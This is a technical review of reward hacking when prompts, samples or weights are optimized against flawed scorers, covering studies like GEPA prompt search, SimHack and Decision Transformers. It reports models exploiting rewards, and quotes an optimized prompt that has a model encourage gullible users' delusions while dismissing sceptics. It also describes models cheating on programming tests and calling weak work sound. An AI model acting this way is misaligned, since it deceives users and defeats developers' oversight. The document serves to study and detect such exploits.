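Picking the best of 100 outputs from a single ordinary prompt is a much weaker search, and it returns the one-in-a-million sentence only about once in 10,000 attempts. Gradient descent can be much stronger because, if the path is smooth enough, it can follow small increases in the score towards an exploit rather than finding one by chance.

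Turner compared exhaustive search with human planning, saying that he usually considers at most three options when he plans. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that people who search this little still fall for scams and join cults. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but blamed many of these cases on people who design ideas to mislead others.

It takes hardly any search to exploit a scorer's common errors. If a preference model gives longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, a developer who tries just two prompts, one of which asks for more detail, may already pick the worse one.

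## The view that prompt search leaves its exploits in plain sight

When a scorer overrates long answers and a search picks a prompt with an instruction to add detail, the exploit is in the prompt, where anyone can read and delete it. Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll (2026) argue for prompt search on these grounds in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. Like Turner, they expect a search against a flawed scorer to find exploits. But a language model that improves prompts by rewriting them has to put each strategy into words, whereas reinforcement learning stores the strategy in weights that are hard to read. They call learning in readable form "legible learning", and expect similar benefits from optimizing scaffolds, the programs that call a language model one or more times to complete a task.

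A popular way to catch a trained model exploiting its reward is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll point out several limits of this method. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and others may come to write reasoning that people can't follow. A model can also reach a bad answer in a single pass through its network, leaving no written reasoning to check. This is more of a problem in chat than in programming, where cheating usually takes planning. Even when the reasoning reveals an exploit, developers have no direct way to edit it out of the weights.

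Each chain of thought also covers only one response, so someone who reads a small sample can easily miss that a model flatters a few of its users. If a written rule in the model's prompt causes the flattery, the reader can find that rule without seeing a response to one of those users.

### How GEPA rewrites prompts

Biddulph and Carroll ran their searches with GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), a prompt optimizer that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). One language model, the executor, does the task and keeps its weights frozen. Another, the optimizer, rewrites the executor's system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions it receives before each task. The search runs as follows:

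1. Start a pool with one simple prompt, and score it on a set of validation tasks.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the executor with it on a small batch of training tasks.
3. Show the optimizer the prompt, the executor's responses and their scores, along with any written feedback from the scorer, such as a compiler's error messages. The optimizer works out what went right or wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
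4. Run the executor with the new version on the same batch, and discard the new version if the average score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, add the new version to the pool and score it on all the validation tasks.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompt or prompts for each validation task. It drops any prompt that another one beats on some tasks and at least equals on the rest, then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with odds proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. If one prompt leads on six of ten tasks and another on the other four, GEPA picks the second one to rewrite 40% of the time, even if its average is much lower. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. When Agrawal and colleagues tested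 the rule on four tasks with a small open model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when it always rewrote the current best prompt.

The optimizer can rewrite a prompt extensively. In one example, the executor had to write a second search query after the first search had found only part of the answer. The optimizer expanded the starting prompt, a single line naming the inputs and the output, into several sections. The new prompt explained that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, so the second query should look for a related thing that is still missing, and it gave examples. Someone who knows the task can check whether advice like this makes sense.

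If a certain kind of wrong answer keeps getting high scores, the optimizer can write an instruction to produce it, just as it would write good advice. Disguising the instruction wouldn't raise the score, which depends on the executor's responses and not on how the prompt looks. If developers made a check for suspicious prompts part of the score, the search would favour exploits that the check misses, just as it does when a second scorer is added.

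### Three tasks with flawed rewards

Biddulph did the work as a fellow of MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley. He and Carroll built three environments, each with a task and a deliberately flawed reward function. They chose flaws that a model can exploit without writing out any reasoning.

Hinted MMLU uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. A model earns the reward by following the hint where there is one and answering correctly where there isn't, so a model that answered every question correctly would earn it on only half. The setup resembles training data in which the answer key has leaked and is sometimes wrong.

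In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users bring the model false or speculative ideas. The model also receives "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show that some users follow an AI's advice without question and others are sceptical. The reward function favours agreeing with the trusting users, so the model earns the most reward by working out who is gullible and encouraging only their delusions. Biddulph and Carroll meant this to capture how training on user feedback can make a chatbot sycophantic.

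In Word Chain, the model links words through familiar phrases. ROCK, ROLL, DICE is a valid chain because of "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model then has to criticize its own chain. A second language model sees this criticism when it grades the result, so pointing out a weak link may lower the score. The model does better if it calls every link sound, and training on this reward could make it overconfident.

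### How often the prompts and the reasoning revealed the exploit

In each environment, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA and also trained models with reinforcement learning. They then looked for mentions of the exploit in GEPA's prompts and in the trained models' chains of thought. They compared prompted and trained models that exploited the reward about equally often, because a method that produced less exploitation would also have had less to reveal.

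A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described what the model was doing. In all three environments, trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned the exploit less consistently. The difference was especially clear in Targeted Sycophancy, where the trained models' reasoning only sometimes mentioned that the user's belief was false and very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on how trusting they were.

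One of GEPA's prompts for the same environment spelled out the whole procedure. The executor was to search the memories for signs of how the user handles advice. Users who consulted doctors or lawyers, or who checked facts for themselves, counted as sceptics, and the executor was to attribute their suspicions to stress or errors of perception. Users who acted on advice without review counted as believers, and the executor was to confirm their suspicions with talk of covert surveillance and quantum technology. It was also to recommend therapy to sceptics and encryption to believers.

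Much of the rest was about style, such as putting key phrases in bold and leaving out section headings. Prompts like this can be tedious to check, and Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari say in *PrefPO* that existing prompt optimizers tend to write verbose, repetitive ones. Biddulph and Carroll therefore developed a way to automatically remove instructions that don't contribute to the reward. Their shortened sycophancy prompt contained little more than the two types of user and how to respond to each.

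The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because chains of thought tend not to reveal exploits like these three. In programming tasks, where the reasoning usually reveals cheating, prompts would probably have a smaller advantage. Although a significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it, some did not, and a developer who only read the prompts would have approved those.

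### Deleting the exploit

Once an exploit is written in a prompt, someone can delete it and keep the useful instructions. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitizing the prompt. They had a language model do it, but they think a person could do it carefully because each search produces only one prompt. After the deletions, the models generally exploited the reward less. They earned less of the flawed reward but did better on the true one, which measured what the designers wanted.

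An invented example for Hinted MMLU shows why the two rewards move in opposite directions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions. If its prompt makes it follow every hint, it earns the reward on all of the hinted half and 80% of the other half, or 90% of questions overall, but it answers only 40% correctly. If deleting the instruction makes it ignore the hints, it answers 80% correctly and earns the reward on little more than 40%.

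A developer who knows only the flawed reward would see this as a collapse. If the developer then resumed the search from the cleaned prompt, the reward would again favour the hint-following instruction, and GEPA would probably add it back. So the developer has to either delete the instruction after the search has ended or repair the reward.

Biddulph and Carroll recommend such repairs as a separate use of the method. A developer could run a prompt search in a new training environment, read the winning prompt for exploits and fix the environment before training any model's weights in it. For Hinted MMLU, the fix would be to remove the hints from the data, and for Word Chain, to cut the model's commentary before the grader sees the answer. The fix protects every model later trained in the environment, by whatever method.

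Optimized prompts can also reveal parts of a reward that aren't flaws. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often included an instruction to direct sceptical users to mental health professionals. For those users, the reward function included a criterion that the response should suggest talking to a human.

### Strategies that never reach the prompt

In two of the three environments, none of GEPA's prompts earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This may be because GEPA makes a few large edits while reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments, or because some strategies are hard to put into words. If the second reason is right, a prompt search could miss the exploits that are hardest to describe, and a model could still learn them when its weights are trained in an environment where the search found no exploits.

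To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll trained a teacher model on the task with reinforcement learning and showed GEPA's optimizer examples of its responses. The optimizer then wrote better prompts, even when it saw only the teacher's answers and none of its reasoning. The technique could work, then, with a teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning or whose reasoning people can't understand. Developers can also use it to study a model they have already trained, by turning some of what the model learned into a readable prompt. But the teacher closed only part of the gap, so a prompt made this way doesn't fully describe the teacher's behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll suggest going further by training the optimizer itself with reinforcement learning, or by training the teacher to explain what it has learned.

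An exploit can also stay out of the prompt because the executor already uses it. An early version of Word Chain asked the model to explain, with a ruthlessly critical eye, how strong each phrase was. The executor often wrote no criticism, even before GEPA had changed anything. It was already exploiting the grader, so the optimizer didn't need to tell it to. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They conclude that testing whether an environment encourages an exploit may require starting with a model that doesn't already use it. That could be difficult with current models, which have usually had a lot of reinforcement learning before a developer writes a prompt for them.

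### Readable instructions with unexpected effects

Sometimes deletion removed the main description of an exploit but left other text that still caused it. In Hinted MMLU, some hints were fake scripts that seemed to grade the model against a particular answer. A leftover line describing the model as a logic engine working with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a leftover instruction to use certain technical jargon tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Examples of the bad behaviour could have the same effect without an accompanying rule. In all these cases, Biddulph and Carroll found less exploitation than with the full prompt, but some remained. They think a careful human reader would probably notice such leftovers and ask what they were for.

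An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for a prompt that would make a model fail at competition mathematics. The prompt still had to contain everything the model needed and could not contradict the task. GEPA produced ordinary instructions with a few pieces of trivia mixed in. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 10% of the problems, down from 76% with the plain instructions. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder copied from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A reader would notice the out-of-place trivia but would be unlikely to predict this result. GEPA was searching for failures rather than exploits, and the failure is obvious from the first few responses. An exploit that worked in a similar way would be harder to catch, because its outputs would score well.

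The optimizer's explanation of why a prompt succeeds or fails can also be wrong. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticizes GEPA for leaving no interpretable record of the search, and reports a test on school mathematics problems that started from a defective prompt. GEPA's rewriting lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. A method that labelled each suspected cause of failure and tested it separately reached 87.6% from the same start. The instructions in an optimized prompt are therefore guesses about what raises the score, and some may do nothing or do something else. Biddulph and Carroll's shortening method helps by removing instructions that turn out not to matter.

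Other exploits are easy to read but look like good practice. Wahi describes a working system in which a prompt edit raised a judge's approval by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the system's defect reports any more precise. A reviewer could easily mistake such an edit for a harmless rule about terminology. Biddulph and Carroll had planted the flaws themselves and had a true reward to compare with the flawed one, so they could confirm that their deletions worked. A developer who has only the flawed scorer needs an independent measure of quality, such as expert review of the outputs, to tell whether a deletion removed an exploit or a useful instruction.

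## The view that the danger depends on which outputs a method can reach

Biddulph and Carroll favour prompt search because people can read the prompts it produces. Wahi accepts this advantage but doesn't think it makes prompts safer in general. In a framework published in September 2026, Wahi compares three ways to raise a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its samples, and revising its prompt. The last two leave the weights frozen, so they are forms of input search. Wahi argues that none of the three is always safest, because the danger depends on whether a method can reach the outputs that a particular scorer overrates. The framework consists of mathematics and a small computed example, and includes no new experiments on language models.

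### The gap between score and quality

A policy is a model's rule for answering, which gives every possible output a probability. Fix a question, and let P be the policy that results from some prompt, set of weights or selection rule. If s(y) is the score of output y and q(y) is its true quality on the same scale, the gap is

$$g(P)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\,s(y)-q(y)\,]$$

A positive gap means the scorer overrates the policy's outputs on average. The base policy P₀ may already have a gap, so Wahi also looks at g(P) − g(P₀), the part that optimization adds. The gap can widen even when outputs improve. If a search raises the score by 30 points and quality by 20, the gap grows by 10.

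Each method can produce some set of policies, and its worst gap is the largest gap in that set. Suppose method B can produce every policy that method A can, and perhaps others. Then

$$A\subseteq B\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sup_{P\in A} g(P)\ \le\ \sup_{P\in B} g(P)$$

Every policy in A is also in B, so the largest gap in B can't be smaller than the largest gap in A.

If training could reproduce the effect of every prompt, weight training would be at least as dangerous as prompting in the worst case. Wahi warns that this premise needs to be shown for the particular model and training method. For instance, training that adjusts only a few weights might not imitate every long prompt. The result also concerns the worst policy each method can reach, which a search may never find.

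In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already shown how much the set of policies matters. They call a score hackable if some change of policy raises the score and lowers true quality. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the score while lowering the value.

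That safety disappears if the robot can choose rooms at random. If it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of the days, it scores 0.5 and its work is worth 1.5 rooms a day. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, its score rises to 0.6 but the value of its work falls to 0.6 rooms a day.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite environments, if every random policy is available, a useful score is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as true quality does. If the set of policies is finite, there is always some imperfect score that can't be hacked. A limit on prompt length makes the number of prompts finite, and so the set of policies is finite too. But it doesn't follow that a developer's preference model is one of the scores that can't be hacked.

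### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Often each method can produce some outputs that the other can't, so we can't tell which has the worse gap by checking whether one method's outputs include all of the other's. Wahi therefore also considers how far a policy has moved from the base, measured by KL divergence.

Write e(y) = s(y) − q(y) for the scorer's error, and suppose that all errors lie in a range of width M with midpoint m. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting m from every error changes nothing:

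$$g(P)-g(P_0)=\sum_y \big(P(y)-P_0(y)\big)\big(e(y)-m\big)$$

No error is more than M/2 from the midpoint, so the change in the gap is at most M × ½Σ|P(y) − P₀(y)|. The quantity ½Σ|P(y) − P₀(y)| is the total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Therefore

$$|g(P)-g(P_0)|\ \le\ M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,P_0)}$$

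In the chatbot example, long answers go from 10% to 50% of the total, a KL divergence of 0.51. If the scorer overrates long answers by one point and rates short ones correctly, M is 1 and the gap grows by 0.40, while the bound is 0.505. If every answer becomes long, the gap grows by 0.90 and the bound is 1.07, which is no help because the change can never exceed M. The same is true whenever the KL divergence is above 2.

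Even when the KL divergence is below 2, the bound limits only the gap that optimization adds, not any gap the base policy already had. It also doesn't guarantee that quality improves. A developer could infer an improvement only if they knew that the scorer's errors span a narrow range. If the errors span 0.2 points and the KL divergence is 0.5, the gap can grow by at most 0.1, so a score gain of 0.3 must include a real quality gain of at least 0.2. Few developers know the range of their scorer's errors, and one extreme error can make that range enormous. When the faulty sentence that scores 100,000 appears 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the bound allows the gap to grow by about 20,000 points. If errors have no upper limit, Pinsker's inequality gives no bound. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues imply that a limit on KL divergence still limits how large the gap can get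 if the errors are light-tailed, but not if they are heavy-tailed.

Selection comes with its own limit on KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that drawing n outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one gives

$$D(P_n\,\|\,P_0)\ \le\ \ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from replacing each score with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at percentile u, and the KL divergence of that density from an even spread is ln n − (n−1)/n. Earlier papers often treated this as exact. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, but otherwise it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 for 100 samples.

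*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to other measures, including Rényi divergence. According to Beirami and colleagues, the extension also covers models with continuous outputs, such as image generators, so it applies to someone who tries many starting noises and keeps the best image. But it protects only weakly against a scorer's errors, because the formula passes 2 at 20 samples, and from there Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the gap can change.

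### Moving farther with a smaller gap

The method that moves farther is not always the more dangerous one, even when a bound on the gap grows with distance. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all with a true quality of 0. The scorer rates the middle output 1 and the others 0, so the base policy has a gap of 1/3.

Method A can keep the base policy or change the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Method B can keep it or change them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Method A's change is about 20 times as large, with a KL divergence of 0.280 against 0.013, but it makes the overrated output less likely, so the worst gap stays at the initial 1/3. Method B's smaller change makes that output slightly more likely and raises the worst gap to 0.40.

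A larger example, with five outputs and two scorers, shows how the same method can be fairly safe with one scorer and harmful with the other. One scorer's worst errors are on rare outputs, and the other's worst error is on the most common output.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Rare-error scorer | Common-error scorer | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 |
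| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

The average quality before any optimization is 0.3085. Wahi represents a prompt with limited influence by multiplying each output's probability by exp(t × feature) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The search picks the t between −2 and 2 that gives the best average score. Changing t can make outputs at one end of the table more common at the expense of those at the other. Wahi represents weight training with exponential weighting, which can favour any output the scorer rates highly. Real prompts and training are more complicated, and Wahi doesn't claim that either follows these formulas.

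| Method | Quality with rare-error scorer | Quality with common-error scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Conditioning, at its limit | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| Best of 8 samples | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| Best of 4,096 samples | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.05 | 0.398 | 0.095 |

With the rare-error scorer, selecting from a few samples works well because it mostly finds the best output, c. Quality peaks at 0.680 with 8 samples. With 100 samples it is 0.290, already worse than no optimization, and with more it falls towards 0.100 as nearly every answer becomes output e. Conditioning ends at 0.603 because the limit on t keeps e from dominating. If t could go up to 4, quality would drop to about 0.40.

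With the common-error scorer, the search turns the dial the other way, and output a rises from 50% to 92% of answers. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while quality falls from 0.3085 to 0.042. This is worse than with exponential weighting, which is far more flexible. The scorer rates c nearly as highly as a, so exponential weighting at this strength keeps some of c, while the dial can't favour a without making c rarer.

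Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, highly capable agents tend to cause catastrophes when they pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Limiting the agents' capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Similarly, selection with the rare-error scorer works best with 8 samples. With the common-error scorer, keeping the better of two samples lowers quality to 0.179, so it is best not to select at all.

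### Why a short prompt can change behaviour a lot

The limit on t in Wahi's example restricts behaviour directly. Developers who optimize prompts more often limit the text, for example by capping its length or the number of edits. Wahi calls this an artifact constraint, as distinct from a behavioural constraint, which limits how much the outputs change. A cap on prompt length isn't enough to apply Pinsker's inequality, which requires a behavioural constraint.

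In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely. When they chose targets at random from the whole ranking, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b, a small open model. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and a token's original rank was a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed.

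These were older models, and the searches aimed at a single known token, which is easier than producing a long answer that fools a scorer. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that a prompt's length restricts what it can do to one attention head, a component that combines information from different tokens. They did not prove a similar limit for a complete model.

Selection needs far more effort to make such a large change. If the highest-scoring output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, a developer has to draw about 690,000 samples per question to return it half the time. A short prompt with the same effect would pass any length limit, even though the KL divergence would be about 6.2.

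Limits on edits also have loopholes, because one edit can replace a large block of text and a limit on each round allows unlimited change over many rounds. Wahi still finds such limits useful because small changes are easier for people to review, but recommends also checking how the outputs change on a separate set of questions. Measuring the KL divergence itself requires the probabilities of whole outputs under the old and new prompts, which companies that host models don't always provide.

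Combining methods can also get around a limit on one of them. The formula for selection measures distance from the model with its current prompt. If an optimized prompt raises the faulty sentence's probability to 1%, picking the best of 100 samples usually returns it, although the same selection with the original prompt almost never would. A developer who checked only the selection step would find it within its limit.

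### What a search finds

Wahi's results describe what a method could produce, but not what a particular search will find. Skalse and colleagues' definition has the same limitation, because under it a score is hackable if any harmful change of policy raises it, however unlikely a search is to make that change.

The difference is large in practice. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect scores in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids with a goal square. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that any useful score that ranks policies differently from true quality is hackable in such environments, but true quality rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments.

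Karwowski and colleagues explain this with geometry. The available policies form a solid with flat faces, and the optimizer climbs towards the corner with the highest score. It starts in a direction that improves both score and quality. When it reaches a face it has to turn, and moving along some faces raises the score but lowers quality. Whether the optimizer meets such a face depends on its route as well as the shape of the solid.

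In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under selection, and under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows. In Wahi's example, true quality rises and then falls with the rare-error scorer, and falls throughout with the common-error scorer. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer with an independent measure of quality can find the best number of samples fairly easily.

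Prompt search has no such smooth route. An optimizer like GEPA jumps between sets of instructions proposed by a language model. It could find an easily described exploit, such as agreeing with gullible users, within a few rounds, yet never try a string of gibberish that would score higher. Both are within reach of the frozen model, but the language model proposing the instructions is much more likely to suggest the first. Wahi thinks such differences in search, and differences in feedback, may help explain why published comparisons of prompting and reinforcement learning disagree.

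How a method searches also matters when two methods change the same weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. Many policies can solve a new task. Reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original model in KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning could end up much farther away. Weight training can therefore be able to reach a very wide range of policies and still stay close to its starting point. Staying close helps if the scorer's errors are on outputs that the original model rarely produces, but not if they are on common ones.

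The same algorithm can start exploiting a scorer at very different times. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small language models solved programming problems and could cheat on the tests, and measured how long it took until at least half of a model's attempts were cheating. For the same starting model, this time varied widely with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. Cheating came sooner with more attempts per problem and when easy problems came before hard ones. A model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the 50% threshold than one that cheated less.

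Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that learns from a few runs how cheating spreads, and used it to look for a safer order of problems. With the order they found, models trained 96.6% longer before cheating took over, even though the problems and loopholes were the same.

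## Whether a model can be trusted with targets beyond its training data

Marks expects an agent that imitates recorded play to act like a high-scoring person when asked for a high score. Researchers can test part of this by asking a model for a specific score and counting what it earns. The hardest requests are for scores above any in the training data, because no recorded run shows how to earn them.

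### How a Decision Transformer takes a target

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presented the best-known model of this kind. The model uses the architecture of the GPT language models but is trained on recorded runs of a game or a simulated robot. At each step, it receives the state, such as the picture on the screen, and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the run. It also receives the returns-to-go, states and actions from a limited number of earlier steps. It learns to predict the next action in the recording from these inputs.

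If a three-step run earned 0, 1 and 2 points, its returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 2. At run time nobody knows the future total, so the user supplies a target. If the user asks for 5 points and the first action earns 1, the next return-to-go is 4, and so on until the run ends.

The Decision Transformer can pick out good behaviour that is rare in its training data. In one test, an agent earned a reward only if it picked up a key in the first room, crossed an empty room and then reached a door in the third. Random movement succeeded 3.1% of the time, while a Decision Transformer trained on 10,000 random runs succeeded 94.6% of the time.

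A model that imitated only the successful runs did just as well as the Decision Transformer, at 95.1%. On simulated robots with plenty of data, the Decision Transformer also scored about the same as a model that imitated the best 10% of the data. Training on the weaker runs as well helped more when data were scarce. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for the model that imitated the best 10%, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100.

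### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues then varied the target over a wide range. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost exactly in the Atari game Pong and with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, another Atari game, asking for more than the best return in the data still improved the score, so the model can sometimes extrapolate. But its Seaquest score in the main comparison was only 2.5 on the same scale, so this is weak evidence about targets beyond skilled play.

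Some models fail when given targets beyond their training data. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover's *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that sees only the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. Both were trained on three sets of Walker recordings. With the two better sets, RvS handled targets above the data. With the third, in which most runs had low returns, its performance dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed stable on all three.

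The transformer's returns seem to stay steady because the model largely ignores the target. It receives the target and the state as separate tokens, so it can learn to give the target very little weight. Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by merging the two tokens, so that the model could no longer ignore the target. Its returns then followed the target closely and fell quickly when the target was outside the training data.

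Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found the same problem in a model that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. Its first layer gave most of its attention to states and little to returns-to-go, and the robot earned far more than the user requested at every target they tried. They redesigned the model so that one part attends only to returns-to-go, which cut the average gap between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

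The problem persists in newer models. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several variants of the Decision Transformer and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. With HalfCheetah, changing the target made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect match in 2021 for the same robot, though the two tests may have used different recordings or ranges of targets.

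A model that ignores its target is hard to break with an extreme request, but users also can't make it aim for a lower return. Marks and Steiner both see safety in modest targets, such as a fixed score or a rating that people regularly achieve. Such targets offer no protection if the agent pursues a high return whatever the user asks for, as the four-legged robot did.

Nguyen and colleagues found a way to make excessive targets harmless without ignoring them. They took recorded runs with returns in the top 5%, raised each stated return by a random amount that put it above the best in the data, and trained the model to produce the original actions anyway. A request for an impossible return then leads to roughly the behaviour of the best recorded runs, much like Marks's request for a high percentile. They also gave high-return runs more weight in training, a scheme adapted from Kumar and Levine's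 Model Inversion Networks, which propose a design for a requested score. On simulated robots, the method improved average performance by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer.

Targets above the range of the training data can even be useful. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gave return targets to a world model, which predicts the next several states and rewards, and trained a separate policy on its predictions. Targets above the data's range generally produced better policies than targets within it, and the world model's predictions were generally more accurate too. Ding's explanation is that a high target makes the world model's predictions optimistic. On one HalfCheetah dataset, however, results got worse once the target passed 0.4 on Ding's scale. The best target varied from task to task, and the policy didn't always earn the target return, so the target was in effect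 a setting for the developer to tune.

### Rare targets and lucky runs

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a perfectly trained model would do. Let μ(a | s) be how often the recorded players chose action a in state s, and let R be the target. By Bayes' rule, the model chooses a with probability

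$$\pi(a\mid s,R)=\mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(R\mid s,a)}{P(R\mid s)}$$

It therefore favours actions that often led to a total of R in the data.

They then proved a limit on how far such a model can fall short. Suppose that a run has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and that at any step the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε. Let α be the share of recorded runs that earned exactly R, taken from the starting state where this share is smallest. If J(R) is the average return that the model achieves with target R, then

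$$R-J(R)\ \le\ \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a ten-step game with an ε of 0.001, if half of the recorded runs reached the target, the model falls short by at most 0.4 points on average. The limit rises to 1.2 points if one run in ten reached the target, and to 10.2 points if one in a hundred did. The last limit is useless because the game's maximum score is 10.

The limit depends on ε/α because rare successes may be accidents. If the environment departs from its usual behavior once in a thousand steps and only one run in a thousand reached the target, accidents could explain every success. Copying the actions from those runs wouldn't make the accidents happen again.

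For example, suppose players choose between a sure payment of 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, and the recorded players chose each option half the time. Everyone who earned 1 had gambled, so with a target of 1 the model always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. It would take the sure payment if the target were 0.9.

Lowering the target doesn't always help. Suppose instead that both options pay either 1 or nothing. The good option pays 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but the recorded players chose the good option only 10% of the time. Then 9% of all runs won with the good option and 9% won with the bad one. With a target of 1, the model picks each option equally often and wins half the time, when always picking the good option would win 90% of the time. The only other total in the data is 0, and with that target the model picks the bad option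 almost every time.

In both examples, the model correctly predicts what the winners did, but some of the winners were lucky. Marks's argument is therefore weaker in environments with a lot of chance, where the highest scorers may be reckless people whose risks paid off.

*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) deals with luck by replacing the return with an advantage. An action's advantage is the expected total after taking it, minus the expected total from the state in which it is taken. In the first gamble, the average player earns 0.5, so the sure payment has an advantage of 0.4. The gamble has an advantage of −0.4, even in the runs where it won. A model conditioned on the highest advantage therefore takes the sure payment. But neural networks estimate the expected totals, so the method depends on a learned scorer.

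### Targets that no recorded run reached

If no recorded run reached the target, α is zero and the limit gives no guarantee, even in an environment without chance. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-step example. At each step, an agent can press a red button for no reward or a blue button for a reward of 1. In one recorded run the agent pressed red and then blue, and in the other blue and then red, so both runs earned 1. Pressing blue twice would earn 2, the highest possible total, but neither run did this, although the data include both buttons at both steps.

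Zhou and colleagues assume that a model given an unfamiliar target chooses from a mixture of the actions it saw in the same state during training. The two recorded runs start with different buttons and count equally in training, so half of the time the model presses red first. It can then no longer reach a total of 2, so its average total is at most 1.5. A model that generalized differently might press blue twice.

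They also proved a result that doesn't need this assumption, for models whose only inputs are the current state and the remaining target. The proof uses two games with different rules, whose recordings contain exactly the same combinations of state, return-to-go and action. The correct opening move is "right" in the first game and "left" in the second. Because the recordings don't distinguish the two games, a model trained on them will fall short of the best total in at least one game by half a point or more on average.

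Experiments have produced similar failures. Zhou and colleagues recorded two kinds of path through a simulated maze, one that reached the goal by a detour and one that covered only the first part of a shorter route. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2, below the best recorded run's score of 71.8. On three robot-arm tasks, the recordings showed the two halves of each job separately, and the Decision Transformer never completed a whole job.

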